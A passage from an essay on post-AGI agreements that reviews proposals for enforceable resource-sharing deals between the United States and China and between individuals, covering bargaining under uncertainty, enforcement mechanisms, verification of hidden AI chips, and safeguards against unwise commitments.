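The tools can be combined. For example, an AI company might promise a government a "fair" share of any extraordinary profits and let arbitrators decide what is fair. The parties wouldn't have to guess today whether those profits will come as dollars, computing time or something that doesn't exist yet.

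Courts will enforce a vague duty only if they have something to measure it against. One American court enforced a promise to market books with "due professional skill", because the publishing industry had standards for marketing books. Another refused to enforce a promise by an author and a publisher to use their "best efforts" to agree on a renewal. This seriously limits agreements about AI, since a transition that remade an industry could also destroy the standards that judges rely on.

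O'Keefe acknowledges a different weakness in renegotiation. If one side has become much stronger by the time talks reopen, the other may not get similar terms again. Many newly independent countries, for example, insisted on renegotiating the concessions that foreign companies had obtained under colonial rule. O'Keefe suggests making the stronger side pay heavily if the talks fail, but someone would have to enforce the payment.

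One objection to this approach is that flexible terms help the stronger party escape its obligations. A resource-sharing deal is valuable mainly because it would bind whichever party ends up most powerful, and that party will also have the most influence over any later decision about what the deal requires. O'Keefe has replied that the later decision only interprets the original promise and doesn't change it. He accepts that there is a trade-off, and that drafters should avoid flexibility where a powerful party could easily exploit it.

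The first part of this reply would not comfort a weaker party that had lost an arbitration it should have won. The second part more usefully suggests fixing the terms that a winner would most want to change, such as each side's share, and leaving open those that nobody can sensibly write yet, such as the form of payment.

### A bargain before anyone knows who will win

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) argues that some deals are possible only while the parties don't yet know how events will turn out. A homeowner, for example, can't insure a house against a lightning strike that has already happened. Similarly, the United States and China might agree to share future resources while neither knows which would otherwise gain a decisive strategic advantage.

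In its main example, each country now has 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will end up with 10,000 and the other with 1. Each country values resources logarithmically, so every tenfold increase is worth the same to it. On this scale, 10,000 units score 4 and 1 unit scores 0. If each country is equally likely to win, its average score without a deal is 2, the same as having 100 units for sure. An even split would give each country 5,000 units, fifty times as much, for a score of 3.7.

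If America's chance of winning is *p*, gambling scores 4*p* for it and an even split scores 3.7, so it prefers the split when *p* is below about 0.92. China likewise prefers the split when its own chance of winning is below about 0.92, so both countries prefer it when *p* is between about 0.08 and 0.92.

Outside that range, the two countries could still agree on an uneven split, but they would gain less from it. Forethought measures the gain as the part of the 10,000 units left over after each country gets just enough to make agreeing as good as gambling. At even odds, 9,800 units are left, compared with 6,016 if America's chance is 90 percent and only 879 if it is 99 percent. At 99 percent, America would demand at least 91 percent of the total.

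Delay can therefore reduce the gain. Suppose the odds are even today, but next year one country will be the 90 percent favourite. Whichever country that is, the gain will have fallen from 9,800 to 6,016. Forethought shows that waiting can never raise the expected gain, as long as both countries agree on the odds and update them rationally.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that countries value resources by their logarithm. If each country wanted as many units as possible, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units to each, slightly more than half the total, so no deal would help. If they valued resources by their square root, an even split would suit both only when *p* was between about 0.30 and 0.70. Overconfidence could also prevent a deal, even under the logarithmic assumption. If each country thought it had a 95 percent chance of winning, each would demand at least 63 percent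 of the total.

### How much to ask of the winner

The limit of 0.92 still applies after the two countries sign. Suppose they agree on an even split at even odds, and America's chance of winning later rises to 99 percent. Breaking the deal would then score 3.96 for America and keeping it would score 3.7, so America will break it unless there is some penalty.

Smaller promises would be easier to keep. The table shows hypothetical deals in which the winner hands over part of its 10,000 units. If each side is equally likely to win, a deal's value before the outcome is known is the square root of the product of the winner's and loser's final amounts.

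| Share the winner hands over | Winner ends with | Loser ends with | Value to each country beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 percent | 9,900 | 101 | 1,000 |
| 10 percent | 9,000 | 1,001 | 3,000 |
| 50 percent | 5,000 | 5,001 | 5,000 |

The even split is the best deal beforehand, but it also gives the winner the most to gain by breaking it. A winner certain to succeed would keep the even split only if the penalty for breaking it were more than half of everything it could seize. For the 1 percent deal, a penalty of just over 1 percent would be enough, yet that deal is worth ten times as much to each country as no deal.

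In the bargaining model used earlier, a dominant state would keep a deal only if it left the state at least 97 percent, so it would keep the 1 percent promise but break the larger ones. If the state valued resources logarithmically, it would settle for about 89 percent and might keep the 10 percent promise too. Forethought mentions more modest deals only briefly, as a last option, but on its own assumptions they look like the best place to start.

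### Ways to make the winner keep the deal

Forethought's first idea for enforcing a larger deal is balanced growth. Both countries would grow in proportion, and each would retaliate if the other moved ahead too fast. Like other forms of reciprocity, this depends on each side spotting cheating and caring about the future, and it fails if a single violation can be decisive. The countries might deliberately leave themselves open to sabotage, much as the superpowers left themselves open to nuclear attack by limiting missile defences. The main danger is that a country could secretly build up the technology it needed to break away.

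The countries could also agree in stages. A first deal might cover only the resources they expect to use within twenty years, with a promise to negotiate again before it ends. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after thirty years, and Forethought thinks this may have made the treaty possible, since nobody knew what Antarctica's resources would be worth. This fits Koremenos's account of expiry clauses, which *Contracting around International Uncertainty* supports with a random sample of international agreements.

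But the Antarctic Treaty's members did not expect any one of them to be able to overpower the rest by the review date. If America's chance of winning had reached 99 percent by the time the first deal ended, America would demand at least 91 percent in the next one. Both countries would expect this and might race to be ahead when talks began.

Another approach is for each country to bind itself. It could give AI systems control over its retaliation, so that its leaders could not back down after an attack. The Soviet "Dead Hand" system was a crude version, meant to retaliate for a nuclear strike even if the leadership was dead. An AI version could respond to a small violation with a small punishment. A country could also install systems that would damage its own economy or forces if it broke the deal. The weak point is that its rival would have to be sure that these systems would work as promised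 and that nobody had built a way to switch them off.

The legal scholar Oren Perez's *Extra-Constitutional Commitment Mechanisms* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) gives an ordinary example of self-binding. A mayor who builds speed bumps makes a policy harder to reverse than one who lowers the speed limit. Code that carries out a contract automatically could be even harder to undo. Perez warns that such code needs a release mechanism, because parliaments, judges and protesters have little influence over a program that nobody can stop. In a deal between rivals, though, the stronger side might use the release mechanism to get out of its commitments.

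The two countries might instead build a third force together, with AI systems in command and enough weapons to punish either country. A world police force run by humans would tempt people to capture or corrupt it, but Forethought hopes that jointly designed AI commanders could be tamper-proof and easy to check. Like a treaty enforced by each side's own AI, this depends on better ways of inspecting AI. The two countries would also have to finish the force before either was strong enough to defeat it.

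If countries merged some of their functions, breaking an agreement would do them more harm. Members of the European Union gave it control of trade policy, competition rules and, in many cases, their currencies, partly to make war between them unthinkable. For AI, the equivalent might be a single project that both powers run. However, European integration took decades, and Britain still left in 2020 after its voters decided the drawbacks were acceptable. A country that was ahead in AI would also have to give up its lead to join.

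Forethought is unsure whether any of these methods would work but is "more hopeful than not". Combining them would help if they failed for different reasons, but most share a weakness because they depend on each country knowing what the other is building.

### What inspectors could find

Several researchers worked on that problem in 2026, mostly with treaties to limit or halt AI development in mind. They often measure computing power in H100s, after a widely used Nvidia chip.

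Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide oversight of AI chips into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They think the first two are manageable because inspectors can cut the power to a known site, and very few companies can make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. Finding hidden chips is harder. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but the large data centres it has identified house only 15 percent of them.

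Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the power of about 10,000 H100s because it needs unusually large cooling equipment. A hundred H100s fit in an ordinary-looking 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might go undetected if its builder tries to hide it.

How much a hidden site matters depends on what the treaty promises. A site with 100,000 chips would hold roughly half a percent of the world's stock, too little to do much harm to a deal that keeps two countries' computing power in proportion. But it would seriously weaken a ban on research. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that about half of the new methods in two prominent AI models took less than the computing power of eight H100s to develop. Small-scale research could also undermine the proportional deal if it let one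 country get far more out of each chip.

Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits. Governments could start using some of them now, including spies, interviews and rewards for whistleblowers. An American programme for reporting financial fraud pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Methods for checking what a chip is doing need much more research. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly finds that only a small share of the proposed hardware methods are ready to use.

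Rivals also have to trust the measuring equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving an AI cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying verification methods on export controls first. One of them estimates a chip's location by timing its replies to servers in known places.

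Koopmanschap and Barten do not consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, or what would happen after an inspector found a violation. Both questions are critical for a deal meant to bind whichever country wins, because early detection helps only if the other country can still respond.

### Promising money that nobody has yet

Individuals could make early deals too, and they have courts to enforce them. Suppose AI is equally likely to leave Annie and Bob with 100 units of wealth each or with 10 each. Bob worries about ending up poor, while Annie cares only about her average wealth. Bob could promise Annie 30 units if they get rich, in return for 8 if they don't. Annie's average would rise from 55 units to 66. If Bob values wealth logarithmically, his prospects would improve from the equivalent of a guaranteed 31.6 units to about 35.5.

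Forethought also imagines bets on moral questions. Someone who would value money much more if a certain moral theory were true could bet on that theory to have more in that case. An AI that both sides trusted could judge the result.

These agreements are difficult because most of the wealth might not exist yet. If governments later auction new resources, such as rights to collect sunlight in space, people can put today's money in escrow, and whoever wins under the deal can use it to bid. But if governments give every citizen an equal share, today's savings may be tiny by comparison, and a large deal would have to commit people's future shares.

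Common law courts generally do not let people assign income from a contract or grant that doesn't exist yet. At most, a court might treat the attempt as a promise to hand over the income later. That promise is worth less if the person has already spent the income or promised it to several others. The law also limits people's ability to sign away even guaranteed future income, to protect them from their own bad decisions. Forethought concludes that courts would probably not recognise a deal that depends on whether the government will hand out such resources at all. Private arbitrators could hear the case, but without the courts they would have no obvious way to make a newly rich loser pay.

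If the new resources belong to everyone in common, people would have only political influence to trade. Most democracies ban the sale of votes. Swapping votes is effectively legal in the United States, but a swap due decades later seems hard to enforce.

### The case for waiting

The usual advice is to put off permanent decisions until people understand the new world and have had time to think. People who lose a fair bet may regret it, but they have no special complaint. The more serious worry is that people will later realise their reasoning was bad from the start. Children can't sign long-term employment contracts for much the same reason, and adults may understand the value of a share in the solar system about as well as children understand a career.

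In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of state-owned wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for trivial sums, and a small group of insiders became extremely rich. After transformative AI, people who made the same mistake might not be able to earn the money back by working.

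Forethought proposes several safeguards. People might have to pass a test of whether they understand a deal before they sign it. Society could cap what anyone may commit, perhaps at 10 percent of their eventual claim on future resources. Courts could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew when they made them, and the parties could agree in advance to let a future AI model decide this. Rules could also limit what people do with the resources they win, for instance by banning weapons.

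The cap looks like the best of these proposals because it limits the damage from a mistake without requiring anyone to judge who is wise. It would also keep the temptation to cheat small. A power to cancel deals is riskier, since anyone who lost out on a deal would have a reason to call it foolish, and a powerful loser might find a judge or an AI willing to agree.

None of these safeguards protects people outside the deal. Forethought's basic argument is that early deals help everyone who signs and hurt nobody else. That is plausible for Annie and Bob, but about four-fifths of the world's people live outside the United States and China. A treaty that split all future resources between those two countries might be better for people elsewhere than a single winner, because they could play one power off against the other. It would still divide resources they never agreed to give away, as Spain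 and Portugal did in 1494.
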